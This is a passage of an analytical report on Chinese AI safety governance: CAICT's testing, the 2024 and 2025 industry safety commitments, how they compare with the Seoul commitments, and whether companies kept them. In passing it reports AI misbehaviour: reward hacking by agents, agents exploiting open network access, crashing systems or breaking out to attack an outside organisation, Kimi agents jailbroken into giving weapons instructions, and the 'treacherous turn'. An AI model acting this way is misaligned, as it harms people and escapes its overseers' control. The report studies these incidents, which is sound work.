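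Anonymity may help CAICT learn more about the systems in use, because companies might enter fewer models if it published their failures. This argument is weaker for open models, but CAICT might still lose their developers' help with future benchmarks if it named them. CAICT has not publicly explained why it chose anonymity.

### Does CAICT steer the companies, or do they soften its demands?

There is good evidence that CAICT directs the Alliance's work. It manages the Alliance, runs the testing rounds and grades the models. In a June 2024 report, it listed enabling regulatory governance as one of the four main purposes of its testing platform. Its November 2025 report found that Chinese evaluations concentrate on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones tend to focus on severe risks and malicious intentions. Compliance with domestic rules is mainly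 the state's concern, and companies would be unlikely to choose politically sensitive content as a test category if the decision were theirs.

The evidence that companies soften the tests is indirect. Baidu has had a senior figure on the safety committee's expert panel. The preface to CAICT's January 2026 report thanks Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, among others, for guidance and support. Publishing results without names benefits companies that do badly. In 2025, CAICT's published results narrowed to hallucination and coding, which commercial customers want to know about anyway. Companies can also comment on rules before the government makes them. The Alliance's working group on policy and law has organised discussions of an AI law, drafted by legal scholars, that would require safety assessments for "critical AI".

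None of this shows that a company got a requirement dropped, and neither CSET nor Elmgren and Guest report such a case. The tests could be narrower for other reasons. In November 2025 CAICT ranked risks by severity, likelihood and technological maturity, and it gave loss of control "medium-low" priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. CAICT may have sincerely held this view, which would also have suited developers. The ranking alone is not enough to tell whether developers encouraged it.

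Companies also have limited reason to contest these tests, since CAICT cannot block a release and a poor score usually stays out of the news. That would change if regulators began to rely on the results or CAICT started to publish names.

In its January 2026 report, CAICT complained that companies were putting too little effort into shared benchmarks, and that there was no arrangement in which leading companies took charge and smaller ones joined in. As a result, it said, testers had not agreed on methods, data or measures, and their results could not be compared. It proposed that ministries, leading companies and research institutes write safety evaluation standards for each industry. This request for more help suggests that companies have not taken control of the benchmark.

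The complaint could point to a less visible kind of influence, in which developers weaken a benchmark by not helping to write it. Companies know more than CAICT about how their systems fail, and a tester without this knowledge will tend to write easier tests. There is no evidence that Chinese companies do this deliberately. Most of them probably have their engineers work on products instead, and CAICT decides what to test with whatever help it gets.

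## What did companies promise in the AI Safety Commitments?

Companies enter CAICT's tests one round at a time, but in December 2024 seventeen of them also made standing promises about their own conduct. The China AI Industry Alliance (2024) published these AI Safety Commitments as six numbered clauses and listed the signatories by legal name. AI Safety in China reported that the companies signed on 24 December and called the pledge the strongest collective position on safety that Chinese industry had yet taken.

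The promises are voluntary. In the preamble, the companies accept "the oversight of all stakeholders", but the text doesn't name an overseer or set any penalty for breaking a promise.

### Who signed

The table groups the signatories by their main business. The last column lists the five companies that had joined by July 2025, according to Concordia AI.

| Type | Signed in December 2024 | Joined by July 2025 |
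|---|---|---|
| Large platforms | Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, ByteDance (through its cloud business, Volcano Engine), Tencent | – |
| Model start-ups | DeepSeek, MiniMax, Zhipu, 01.AI | – |
| Older AI companies | Fourth Paradigm, iFlytek, Megvii, SenseTime | – |
| Telecoms and hardware | China Mobile, China Telecom's AI subsidiary, Huawei | Honor, Vivo, ZTE |
| Cybersecurity | 360 | Qi An-Xin, Sangfor |

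Most of China's leading model developers signed the commitments, but a few did not. Moonshot AI, a start-up backed by Alibaba, had a reasoning model that competed with OpenAI's o1 by January 2025 but did not sign. StepFun did not sign either, although one of its founders, Zhu Yibo, joined Chinese and foreign scientists in July 2025 in calling for "red lines" that AI systems must not cross. The five later signatories, which brought the total to 22, mostly make phones, network equipment or security software.

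### What the clauses ask for

Each company promises to name a leader responsible for AI safety and to set up a specialised team that assesses the risks of its systems from development to deployment. Each company also promises to define "realistic safety risk baselines" and take "appropriate safety measures" when it releases a model openly. The text doesn't define "realistic" or "appropriate", so each company can decide for itself what they mean.

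The second clause commits companies to test each model before its release and before every update, using red teams (specialists who attack a system to find its weaknesses). For large models, the priorities are reasoning, decision-making and performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. The clause does not mention cyberattacks or weapons, and it does not require companies to let outsiders run or check the tests.

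The law already required part of what the companies pledged. Since August 2023, the Cyberspace Administration has required many public-facing AI services to pass a security assessment before launch (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2026). As written, the pledge is broader because it also applies to models that the public never uses directly.

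The clauses on data and infrastructure are the most concrete, though most large technology companies would do much of what they cover anyway. Signatories promise to watch for data poisoning, in which someone slips corrupted material into a model's training data. They also promise to encrypt the data their services handle and restrict access to it, to protect business secrets, personal privacy and users' uploaded files. For the hardware and software that run their models, they promise regular penetration tests (simulated break-ins) and an emergency procedure that assigns responsibility in advance.

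In the transparency clause, companies promise to disclose how they manage safety and to describe a model's capabilities, suitable uses and limits. They can inform the public of risks through model documentation or service agreements, so a company could meet part of the clause with a paragraph in its terms of service that few customers would read.

The sixth clause is about research on the risks of new kinds of AI.

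None of the clauses mentions political content, although the national standard for generative AI lists it first. Companies already have to control such content by law, so they had little need to promise it. The preamble also refers to earning the trust of "the global community", which suggests the drafters were writing partly for foreign readers.

### How the text compares with the Seoul commitments

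In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found similar and sometimes identical wording in the Seoul and Chinese commitments, and concluded that the Seoul text had probably inspired the Chinese one directly. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, gives more detail on how the Seoul text deals with severe risks. The table draws on both accounts and the Chinese text.

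| Subject | AI Safety Commitments, 2024 | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | A responsible leader and a safety team | Internal structures for safety |
| Testing | Red-teaming, with stress on reliability and commercial uses | Red-teaming for severe threats |
| Transparency | A model's abilities, limits and risks | A model's abilities and limits, plus a published safety framework |
| Data and infrastructure | A full clause on each | Less comprehensive |
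| Open models | "Appropriate" safety measures | No equivalent line |
| Research | Risks of new applications, such as agents and robots | Risks of large models |
| Risk thresholds | "Realistic" baselines | Each developer defines which severe risks are intolerable |
| Risks that cannot be contained | No promise | In extreme cases, no development or deployment |

The most important differences are in the last two rows. A developer that signed the Seoul text promises to decide in advance when a severe risk is "deemed intolerable", and to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep the risk below that threshold. The closest equivalent in the Chinese text is its risk baselines. But a baseline might only be a minimum standard for ordinary products, and companies have not promised to do anything if they miss their own baselines.

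Suppose a company's red team finds, a week before launch, that its new model will write working malware for a complete beginner and that users can easily bypass its refusals. Under the Seoul text, the company should already have stated whether it considers this risk intolerable. If it does, and its engineers can't fix the problem, it must hold the model back. A company that has signed only the Chinese text could describe the risk in the model's documentation, take whatever precautions it considers appropriate, and release the model on schedule without clearly breaking a promise.

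The Seoul promise has a weakness too. Developers choose their own thresholds, so a careless company could set one so high that it would never have to stop.

CAICT, which drafted the Chinese text, probably knew about thresholds when it left them out. When it asked the signatories in early 2025 to describe their methods for evaluating risk, it referred them to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, company plans that tie safeguards to dangerous abilities. In a January 2026 report, CAICT advised companies to set criteria for how much frontier risk they would accept, again with OpenAI as an example. But in the same report it summarised the Seoul text as a promise to complete specified tests before release, without mentioning thresholds or holding a model back.

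Singer suggests an economic reason for omitting red lines. The Chinese government wanted AI to support growth and, after its earlier crackdown on technology companies, did not want to appear to overregulate them, so red lines may have seemed too restrictive. That would explain the omission without any lobbying by companies, although they might well have welcomed it.

At least three Chinese companies were willing to sign a text with thresholds. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original 16 Seoul signatories. The organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit, and Singer does not take their absence as proof that they lacked interest. The British government added MiniMax and 01.AI to the list on 7 February 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, along with Nvidia and the American start-up Magic AI. This brought the total to 20, and CAICT still counted 20 signatories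 in September 2025.

Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI signed both the Seoul and Chinese texts. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and the other Chinese companies signed only the Chinese text, which has no thresholds. Signing the Seoul text may have required little in practice, however, since AI Frontiers reported in October 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that signed it had fulfilled its commitments.

### The revision of July 2025

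On 26 July 2025, CAICT led the release of a revised text, titled in English "China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework", at CnAISDA's Shanghai plenary. Representatives of Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CCID, the industry ministry's other research centre, helped present it. The revised text has essentially the same first five clauses, a rewritten research clause and a new seventh clause.

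In the new clause, signatories promise to join international dialogues on AI safety and to share experience and good practice in identifying, assessing and preventing risks. The clause also covers public education, skills training and narrowing the gap between countries in access to AI. It fits CnAISDA's diplomatic purpose and includes little about how a company should build a model.

Under the rewritten research clause, companies should pay more attention to the misuse of AI "in frontier fields" and in "high-risk scenarios". Zhang and colleagues read this as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. This is plausible because the head of CAICT warned about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons at the same event, but the clause names no specific field or scenario. The drafters also removed the 2024 clause's references to agents, robots, bias and "uncontrollable elements". The revised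 clause therefore puts more weight on misuse and no longer refers directly to AI that people cannot control.

The revised commitments still lacked thresholds. At the same conference, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks, such as help with biological weapons. Crossing a red line can lead to limits on a model's development or release. Shanghai AI Laboratory also helped to present the revised commitments, but signing them did not commit companies to the laboratory's red lines. A year later, Zhang and colleagues were still recommending that Chinese regulators require developers to adopt policies with thresholds.

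Sources disagree about whether DeepSeek backed the revision. AI Frontiers wrote that DeepSeek and some other important companies were "conspicuously absent" from the second round. Concordia AI found a website listing the five newcomers alongside all 17 original signatories, including DeepSeek.

The disagreement is probably about what counts as signing. The revised text that CAICT released has no list of signatories. In its January 2026 report, CAICT gave 22 as the number of signatories to the Alliance's December 2024 commitments, and separately described the July framework as something CAICT had released. Zhang and colleagues, however, write that the five newcomers signed the updated version. The safest conclusion is that DeepSeek signed in 2024 and that there is no good public evidence that it endorsed the changes. The same may be true of the other 16 original signatories, so DeepSeek's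 absence doesn't show that it had turned against the commitments.

### Does the research clause commit companies to anything?

In the 2024 version, companies promise to "vigorously advance" research on frontier safety, to assess the risks of new applications, and to share their findings with the public. They also promise to build AI that helps with society's most pressing problems.

The clause doesn't require companies to fund anything. It sets no share of revenue, number of researchers, amount of computing power or deadline, so a company could claim to be advancing the field whether it has two safety researchers or 200.

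The duty to share is a little firmer, since the 2024 text asks companies to publish their findings "transparently", but a company could meet it by publishing one harmless paper a year and withholding the worrying results. The 2025 revision seems to have weakened this duty. In the 2024 text, the sentence on sharing came directly after the one on assessing risks, so it covered the results of those assessments. In the 2025 version, sharing is part of the sentence about developing beneficial AI, and the promise to assess misuse comes afterwards with no mention of publication. The change may be unintentional, and there can be good reasons not to publish details of how to misuse a model, but the new wording makes it easier for a company to keep its misuse research private.

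The 2024 clause does not mention coordination. Companies need not consult one another, agree on a research agenda, or give CAICT, a state laboratory or a university access to their models. The 2025 international clause comes closest, because it calls for companies to exchange experience, but it does not specify with whom, and attending a conference would probably be enough.

The research clause therefore gives companies no say over what state bodies study, and the state little control over companies' research. It suggests research topics, which changed between the two versions. If CAICT chose those topics, any influence over research priorities went from CAICT to the companies.

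### The commitments on AI agents

The main text no longer covered agents in July 2025, but in early February 2026 thirteen Chinese companies signed a separate set of safety commitments on AI agents led by the Alliance, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. The newsletter does not name the companies or describe the terms, so it is hard to tell whether the signatories promised anything specific, such as requiring a user's approval before an agent spends money, or only repeated the general language of 2024.

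The timing suggests that the Alliance was not simply reacting to alarm over OpenClaw, since the industry ministry first warned about that agent on 5 February and most other official warnings came in March.

Voluntary promises were also official policy at the time. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes the Alliance's 3 February plenary in Beijing in *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026). At the meeting, Gan Xiaobin, an industry ministry official, called for stronger self-regulation by industry, and Yu Xiaohui of CAICT, the Alliance's secretary-general, made it one of five aims for the year. SESEC lists a new initiative on green AI and six publications from the meeting but does not mention the agent commitments. The companies may have signed them at another event that week.

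Thirteen companies is a small number for an alliance that had 1,439 members at the time, though most of those members do not build agents. It is also fewer than the 22 companies that made the main commitments. Some companies may have been reluctant, or the Alliance may have invited only those with an agent on the market.

CAICT's report of January 2026 does not mention any version of the main commitments later than the one from July 2025.

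### Who wrote the promises?

In its January 2026 report, CAICT says that it researched, drafted and published the 2024 commitments through the Alliance. The report does not mention company drafters, a consultation or earlier versions.

The companies' position changed between the 2024 and 2025 prefaces. In the first, the commitments are launched by an unspecified "we", apparently the companies, whose names are at the end. In the second, they are launched by the members of CnAISDA, led by CAICT. CnAISDA has no known company members, so universities, state laboratories and think tanks were announcing promises that, for the most part, only companies could keep. CAICT nevertheless presented the revision as proof of the determination of "Chinese industry".

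It is unclear whether the companies could change the wording of the commitments. They presumably read the 2024 text before they signed it, and CAICT had a reason to listen to them, because a safety pledge without Alibaba, Tencent or DeepSeek would have had little credibility. Some of the wording suits them. Companies that release open models would prefer "appropriate" measures to a fixed list of requirements, and "realistic" baselines leave them a lot of discretion. But an experienced official who wanted signatures could have chosen those words without being asked, and CAICT could have taken much of the rest from the Seoul text. There is even less evidence that companies influenced the 2025 revision, since CAICT named no company among those who presented it.

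Who wrote the commitments could matter later, because earlier promises of this kind have influenced law. According to Singer, Alliance working groups led by CAICT officials made recommendations and drafted an industry pledge in 2019 and 2020, which became the basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. He thinks the 2024 commitments could foreshadow regulation in the same way, partly because the industry ministry backs CAICT. If regulators turn the commitments into binding requirements, they will start from a text that lets companies set their own risk baselines and doesn't require them to withhold any model.

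## Have the companies kept their promises?

Nobody was assigned to oversee the promises that Chinese companies made in 2024 and 2025, so outsiders have to decide what counts as keeping them.

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments should each have published a frontier safety framework, which is a plan for finding, measuring and limiting severe risks, with thresholds for the risks they consider intolerable. Companies well outside Silicon Valley have done so, including NAVER in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Cohere in Canada, whose frameworks are in the reference list of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

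Signatories of the Chinese text promised less. They agreed to test models before release, have a safety team and do some research. A company could show that it tests its models by publishing results for severe risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, although the text does not require this. It could also name its safety team and the person in charge, and its researchers could publish their work.

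Judging companies by what they publish favours those that like publicity. It can overlook a careful team that publishes nothing and give credit for a framework that a company's engineers never read.

### The record in October 2025 and since

AI Frontiers reported in October 2025 that none of MiniMax, 01.AI and Zhipu (now Z.AI) had fulfilled their Seoul commitments. Compliance among companies outside China was also uneven.

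*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 AI agents, five of them from companies incorporated in China. Only one of those five had a safety framework. Of all 30 agents, half referred to a framework and a third had no documentation of one. Five is a small sample, and Chinese companies may comply without documenting it publicly, according to the index.

The table shows what the main developers had done or described by November 2026. A dash means the published accounts don't cover that item, though the company may still have acted on it.

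| Company | Signed | Plan for severe risks | Tests for severe risks | Safety team | Published safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.AI | Both texts | Helped write a general framework, without promising to follow it | Safety checks before releasing GLM-5.3, and scores for its hacking ability | – | The framework |
| MiniMax, 01.AI | Both texts | Seoul commitments unfulfilled in October 2025 | – | – | – |
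| ByteDance | Chinese text | – | – | New department with a named head | – |
| DeepSeek | Chinese text | – | States that it red-teams its models | – | Work on reward hacking |
| Alibaba | Chinese text | General principles | – | – | A paper on reward hacking |
| Tencent | Chinese text | Framework for data, algorithms and operations | – | – | – |
| Moonshot | Neither | – | Review of its Kimi models | – | – |

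### Z.AI's framework for open models

Z.AI has come closest to publishing a frontier safety framework. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., November 2026) sets out how a developer should handle a powerful model whose weights it plans to publish. Three of the eight contributors work at Z.AI and five at Concordia AI.

The process has six stages. The developer first identifies the risks, sets thresholds for them, analyses whether the model has reached those thresholds, and places it in a green, yellow or red zone. The last two stages are mitigation, which covers the safeguards, and governance, which covers who oversees the process inside and outside the company. The developer can release a green model with full weights. A yellow model needs a restricted or staged release, and a red one stays unreleased while the developer re-evaluates it.

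The framework takes its thresholds from the red and yellow lines in another framework, by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. Its own contribution is an argument for more caution with open models. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for abuse, close accounts and withdraw the model, but it can't do any of this once people have downloaded the weights.

Under the framework, a company that wants to publish a model's weights has to assess the model without its refusals, because somebody will remove them. For example, a model that refuses to write malware could become a capable hacking assistant once its refusals are gone. A company offering the model only as an online service could test it with its refusals and monitoring in place. Tse and colleagues call testing without these safeguards a necessary step before open release. They cite research in which fine-tuning on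 as few as ten unrelated examples brought back knowledge that developers had tried to remove.

Under the framework, a developer decides whether a model is too dangerous by weighing where people will use it, who might misuse it and what they could do with it against society's capacity to withstand the harm. The framework describes this as a holistic judgement and gives no formula for it, so two careful companies could reach different decisions about the same model.

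The framework does not include loss of control in its list of risks. Tse and colleagues say they see no substantial evidence that publishing a model's weights makes this danger worse than a closed release would, and they promise to add it if that changes. But a model can be hard to control whether or not its weights are public, and Z.AI publishes the weights of its leading models. The borrowed red lines partly fill this gap because they include loss of control, and Tse and colleagues present their work as a companion to the broader framework. Nothing in the document commits Z.AI to follow either framework.

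The main reason not to count the Seoul promise as kept is that the framework recommends steps to developers in general, and invites others to build on it, but contains no pledge by Z.AI. It also gives no start date and doesn't name an executive who would decide to hold a model back. A company that had adopted the framework would presumably publish each new model's zone, but the framework discusses Z.AI's own GLM-5.3 without giving its zone.

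### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.AI had already tried part of this approach. On 14 August 2026 it announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for about two weeks, saying it needed to complete security assessments and strengthen the safeguards. The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. Wagner follows the field closely, but he is not neutral, because his organisation wrote the open-weight framework with Z.AI and he gave feedback on it.

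Z.AI had reason to be concerned. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model's hacking ability grew faster than expected late in training. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, the model scored 54.4%, up from 24.4% for its predecessor. Z.AI calls this ability "emergent", although Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise.

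During the delay, a small group of vetted security partners evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access and published the weights. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* confirms that the weights came out roughly on schedule. Z.AI had also said that it would reserve the most sensitive cybersecurity functions for verified users. It can enforce that restriction on its own service, but not on someone else's computer. One later count on the model's download page showed more than 410,000 downloads in a month. Running a model of this size takes expensive hardware, which limits the number of people who could misuse it but would not stop a well-funded group.

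Sources disagree about the licence's terms. IlSoftware.it says the licence requires some large companies that host the model to pass a Z.AI security review, while *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says it is the MIT licence, a standard permissive licence with no such requirement. A review requirement would give Z.AI a little influence over how others use the model after release.

The delay is real evidence that Z.AI changed its practice, because the company gave up two weeks in a fast-moving market. It is weaker evidence that anyone tested thoroughly for severe risks. The model card gives detailed scores for GLM-5.3's capabilities but no results from the safety evaluations. A reader can't tell how often the model refused malicious requests, whether the partners tested a version without safeguards, or what Z.AI would have done if they had found something alarming. The Seoul commitments would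 have required Z.AI to decide in advance how to respond to such a finding.

### New teams and new limits

ByteDance has the strongest claim to have set up a safety team, although this took nearly two years from when it signed the Chinese text. In August 2026, TechNode's *ByteDance Reportedly Forms New AI Data and Safety Department* (2026) described a new top-level department for AI data and safety. In October, Seed, the unit that develops ByteDance's models, announced its own department, called Alignment and Preparedness.

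Lianhe Zaobao's *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险* describes ByteDance's new AI safety and alignment department, citing an internal email. Yan Lin heads the department and reports directly to Wu Yonghui, who runs Seed. It takes over an existing responsible AI team and some staff who worked on chat models. The department will write rules for how models behave, build safety evaluations and train models to follow human intentions. It will also work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which goes further than ByteDance promised.

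Seed set out to hire only ten researchers, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). Computing power may matter more than headcount. The News International's *China's ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive* reports that Seed promised the team resources comparable to those of its frontier model teams and would seek independent validation through academic and institutional partners. If Seed does both, the team could become one of the better-equipped safety teams in China. In November 2026 it was a few weeks old and had published no results.

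Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks* reports that Moonshot was reviewing its Kimi models in September after researchers got Kimi agents to explain how to carry out assassinations and make biological weapons. In late October Concordia AI reported that Kimi had new limits on cyber offence. The researchers had exposed different dangers, so the review may not have led to these limits. Moonshot acted without having promised anything, which makes it harder to attribute similar steps by signatories to their commitments.

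### What the companies publish

DeepSeek says it tests its models for safety and red-teams them throughout development, but outsiders cannot learn what the tests found from its general description of them. It also advises people who use its agents to restrict the agents' permissions, isolate complex tasks and require human approval for important actions. These precautions are sensible, but they leave much of the work to the customer.

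In October 2026 Concordia AI described how DeepSeek reduces reward hacking in agents, where a system finds a way to score well on a task without doing what its designers wanted. In a well-known example from 2016, a boat-racing agent trained by OpenAI kept circling a lagoon to hit the same three targets instead of finishing the race. Alibaba's Qwen team published a paper on reward hacking in June and concluded that it is an inevitable result of long training towards an imperfect goal.

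This work counts towards the promise to advance safety research, but the companies would probably do it anyway, because a coding agent that cheats on its tests is a bad product. Research on whether a model helps with biological weapons has no such commercial use.

Technical papers also contain most of what the public knows about accidents inside Chinese labs. Colville surveyed them in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, written for the Australian think tank ASPI. The labs described agents that used network access left open in their test environments, and some that crashed internal systems. None reported an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment or attacking an outside organisation, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. But Colville also found that many Chinese labs withhold details of their internal safety tests and have no policy to protect whistleblowers, so the lack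 of reports is only weak evidence that no such incident has happened in China.

### What outsiders have measured

Concordia AI runs the most systematic Chinese attempt to measure these risks from outside the companies. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform started in 2025 with models from 15 Chinese and foreign developers. It covers cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. As *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* explains, companies' own assessments lack a common standard and independent verification, while one-off tests by outsiders don't show change over time. The platform therefore tracks models from quarter to quarter.

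Concordia AI's report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. The company launched version 2.0 in July. By August it had reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold.

These trends cover developers as a group, so they do not show whether a particular Chinese company kept a promise. A risk index can also rise because models have become more capable, even if their safeguards are no worse, and some of the jump might come from the change of version. The first-quarter result is more useful. It suggests that developers had made progress on the harms that customers and regulators complain about, but little on the one that Z.AI and Concordia AI later left out of their list of risks.

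Concordia AI monitors the risks of frontier models, but it also writes frameworks with one developer of those models and comments on that developer's releases in the press. There is no sign that this has affected its scores. Still, few organisations in China do this kind of work, and a grader with no ties to the companies would be easier to trust.

The Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, grades companies' safety practices rather than their models. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to three companies, DeepSeek from China, xAI from the United States and Mistral from France. The reviewers concluded that inadequate safety was a global problem rather than a regional one. DeepSeek's grade is hard to reconcile with its account of testing throughout development, although companies that disclose little tend to do badly in outside reviews.

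Foreign governments also test Chinese models, with or without the developer's help. CAISI completed an assessment of Z.AI's GLM-5.2 in July 2026, 22 days after the company published the weights, and judged that it was probably the most capable open model at its release. That capability strengthens the case for careful testing, but the finding doesn't show whether Z.AI had done any.

### Are the promises only symbolic?

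A critic could say that the companies signed because signing had no downside for them. Two years after the first commitments, only Z.AI had helped to publish anything resembling a frontier safety framework, and Z.AI had not promised to follow it. Much of the most visible progress came in the second half of 2026, after models had become better at hacking and American labs had disclosed serious incidents, and those events explain the timing better than a pledge from 2024 does.

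The usual reply is that Chinese companies put binding rules first. Mint points out that many Chinese safeguards come from the government rather than from voluntary promises, and that a company that neglects the rules can lose its market. Lianhe Zaobao reports that Chinese model developers have mostly handled safety and alignment within their general compliance systems, and that Seed was reportedly the first frontier lab in the country to set up a separate department for this work. On this view, a published framework is the wrong thing to look for when judging what Chinese companies do about safety.

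In *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, an episode of the Trivium China Podcast, Kendra Schaefer argues that China takes AI risk seriously but rejects the premise that its own progress is the problem. Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium, says people who call Beijing dismissive overlook how much regulation it is planning.

The reply explains where the companies' effort went, but it is a weaker defence of how they handled severe risks, because the binding rules deal mainly with content and registration. A model can answer every politically sensitive question correctly and still help someone build a weapon. The Kimi case suggests this gap can be large, since researchers got dangerous instructions from Moonshot's agents even though the company works under the same rules as its competitors.

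Chinese companies may also be complying in ways the public cannot see. Rules from 2025 require them to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public, so regulators may know about failures and repairs that outsiders do not. American federal law does not guarantee public disclosure either, but OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their own incidents in 2026.

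This may be changing. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, published in November 2026, describes corporate safety governance as moving from voluntary commitments towards specific requirements in research, testing and release decisions. ByteDance's department and Z.AI's delay fit that description, but MiniMax and 01.AI, which made the more demanding Seoul promises, fit it less clearly.

### Does company research shape national priorities?

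Companies could influence the state's research agenda without committee seats if officials took up questions that company researchers had raised first. The cases so far show little sign of this. ByteDance's new department will study chemical, biological and nuclear risks, but TC260 listed misuse of AI for such weapons in September 2025, a year before the department existed. The word "Preparedness" in the department's name also recalls OpenAI's framework, so ByteDance may have been following foreign labs as much as its own government. Z.AI took its red lines from a state laboratory and Concordia AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* credits academia with supplying the expertise to identify frontier risks and inform policy.

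Open models are the most plausible exception, because Z.AI has experience releasing them that state bodies lack. TC260 has recommended that developers and open-source communities write shared rules on risk disclosure and prohibited uses. Tse and colleagues attribute this advice to version 2.0 of the committee's framework, from September 2025, but their bibliography lists version 3.0, from September 2026. If the 2025 date is right, the committee gave this advice almost a year before Z.AI delayed any weights. The GLM-5.3 release could have influenced the advice if it dates from 2026, though the committee would have had only a month to respond, which is a short time for a standards body.

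Companies produce findings that the state wants. Z.AI reported that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, and it built a public ledger of flaws that it described as already known. According to Colville, the company later removed the ledger from its website and now says it will publish future findings through state vulnerability databases. He takes this as a sign that the government controls disclosure channels even when a lab wants to be open. The authorities will still receive Z.AI's research, but they will have more say over who else sees it.

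## How are companies tied to the state laboratories?

Chinese companies publish few tests of whether their models could cause severe harm, and much of the public evidence on this comes from state laboratories. Governments fund these laboratories, but company founders have run two of them, and companies develop nearly all the models the laboratories test.

### Money and leadership

The table covers five laboratories that do safety work or have close ties to companies. The first three entries draw on *Chinese AISI Counterparts*. A dash means the laboratory's published work shows no clear tie to a large AI developer.

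| Laboratory | Government backers | Clearest company tie |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | City of Shanghai | SenseTime's founder was director until late 2023 |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | City of Beijing, Ministry of Science and Technology | Organised joint principles with an industry body |
| Peng Cheng Laboratory | City of Shenzhen, Guangdong province | Supplied computing power for Huawei and Baidu models |
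| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) | A Beijing city bureau supervises it | – |
| Zhejiang Lab | Zhejiang province | Director founded Alibaba Cloud |

Some unofficial sources describe the Shanghai and Peng Cheng laboratories as national laboratories. If these sources are right, both laboratories probably also receive central government money.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, which opened in 2020, has had the closest link to a single company. Tang Xiao'ou, who founded the computer vision company SenseTime, directed the laboratory until he died in late 2023. Elmgren and Guest also found some overlap in staff between the laboratory and SenseTime but did not measure its size. Tang's successor, Zhou Bowen, had been a researcher at IBM for many years.

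There is no evidence that Tang chose safety topics to suit SenseTime, although a director can influence a laboratory far more than a committee member can. In November 2023 the laboratory released MM-SafetyBench, a test of chatbots that can read images. It showed that a model was more likely to explain how to make a bomb if the user attached a picture of one. The subject was close to SenseTime's business, but many other AI companies were also working on such models. OpenAI, an American company with no role in the laboratory, influenced what the researchers counted as harmful, because the 13 kinds of harm in the test came from its usage policy by way of an earlier paper.

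BAAI has mostly dealt with companies by bringing them together. In 2019 it led work on the Beijing AI Principles with two universities and an industry body that included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. The principles called for continuous research on the risks of superintelligence, years before most Chinese companies said much about them. BAAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory also hold both vice-chair posts on the China Cyberspace Security Association's AI committee, where they outrank Alibaba Cloud and Huawei, which helped to start it.

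Peng Cheng Laboratory provided the computing power for Huawei's PanGu-α and Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan, which were among the most advanced Chinese models of 2021. It is unclear whether the laboratory has done the same for newer models. This was state support for companies, which would give a company reason to stay on good terms with the laboratory.

Peng Cheng's director, Gao Wen, has also written about losing control of AI. In 2021 he co-wrote a paper on the dangers of artificial general intelligence with Huang Tiejun, BAAI's dean, and others. It discussed the "treacherous turn", in which an AI system cooperates with people only until they can no longer switch it off. The paper proposed making AI systems easier to interpret and standardising parts of their development. Huang did not list BAAI as his affiliation, so the paper is better evidence of what the scientists thought than of what their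 laboratories had decided to study.

Less is known about the company ties of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which shares its name with Andrew Yao (Yao Qizhi in Chinese). Singer and colleagues listed CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI as CnAISDA members that had done substantial work on safety evaluations, but did not list Qi Zhi.

### Tsinghua University and Z.AI

Z.AI grew out of research at Tsinghua University rather than a state laboratory. Tse and colleagues' profile of the company describes it as "derived from technology transfer of Tsinghua University". Tsinghua is also at the centre of CnAISDA.

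This shared background probably makes it easier for Z.AI's staff to reach people who advise the government. It may also help explain why Z.AI signed the Seoul commitments before any other Chinese company. But a company's origins don't show who controls it now. The profile does not mention whether Tsinghua owns shares in Z.AI or has a say in its research.

### The risk framework

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published version 1.0 of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. Under the framework, developers assess a risk by considering the setting in which a model will operate, the source of the threat, and the abilities the model would need to cause harm. The source could be a criminal who misuses the model or a fault in the model's goals.

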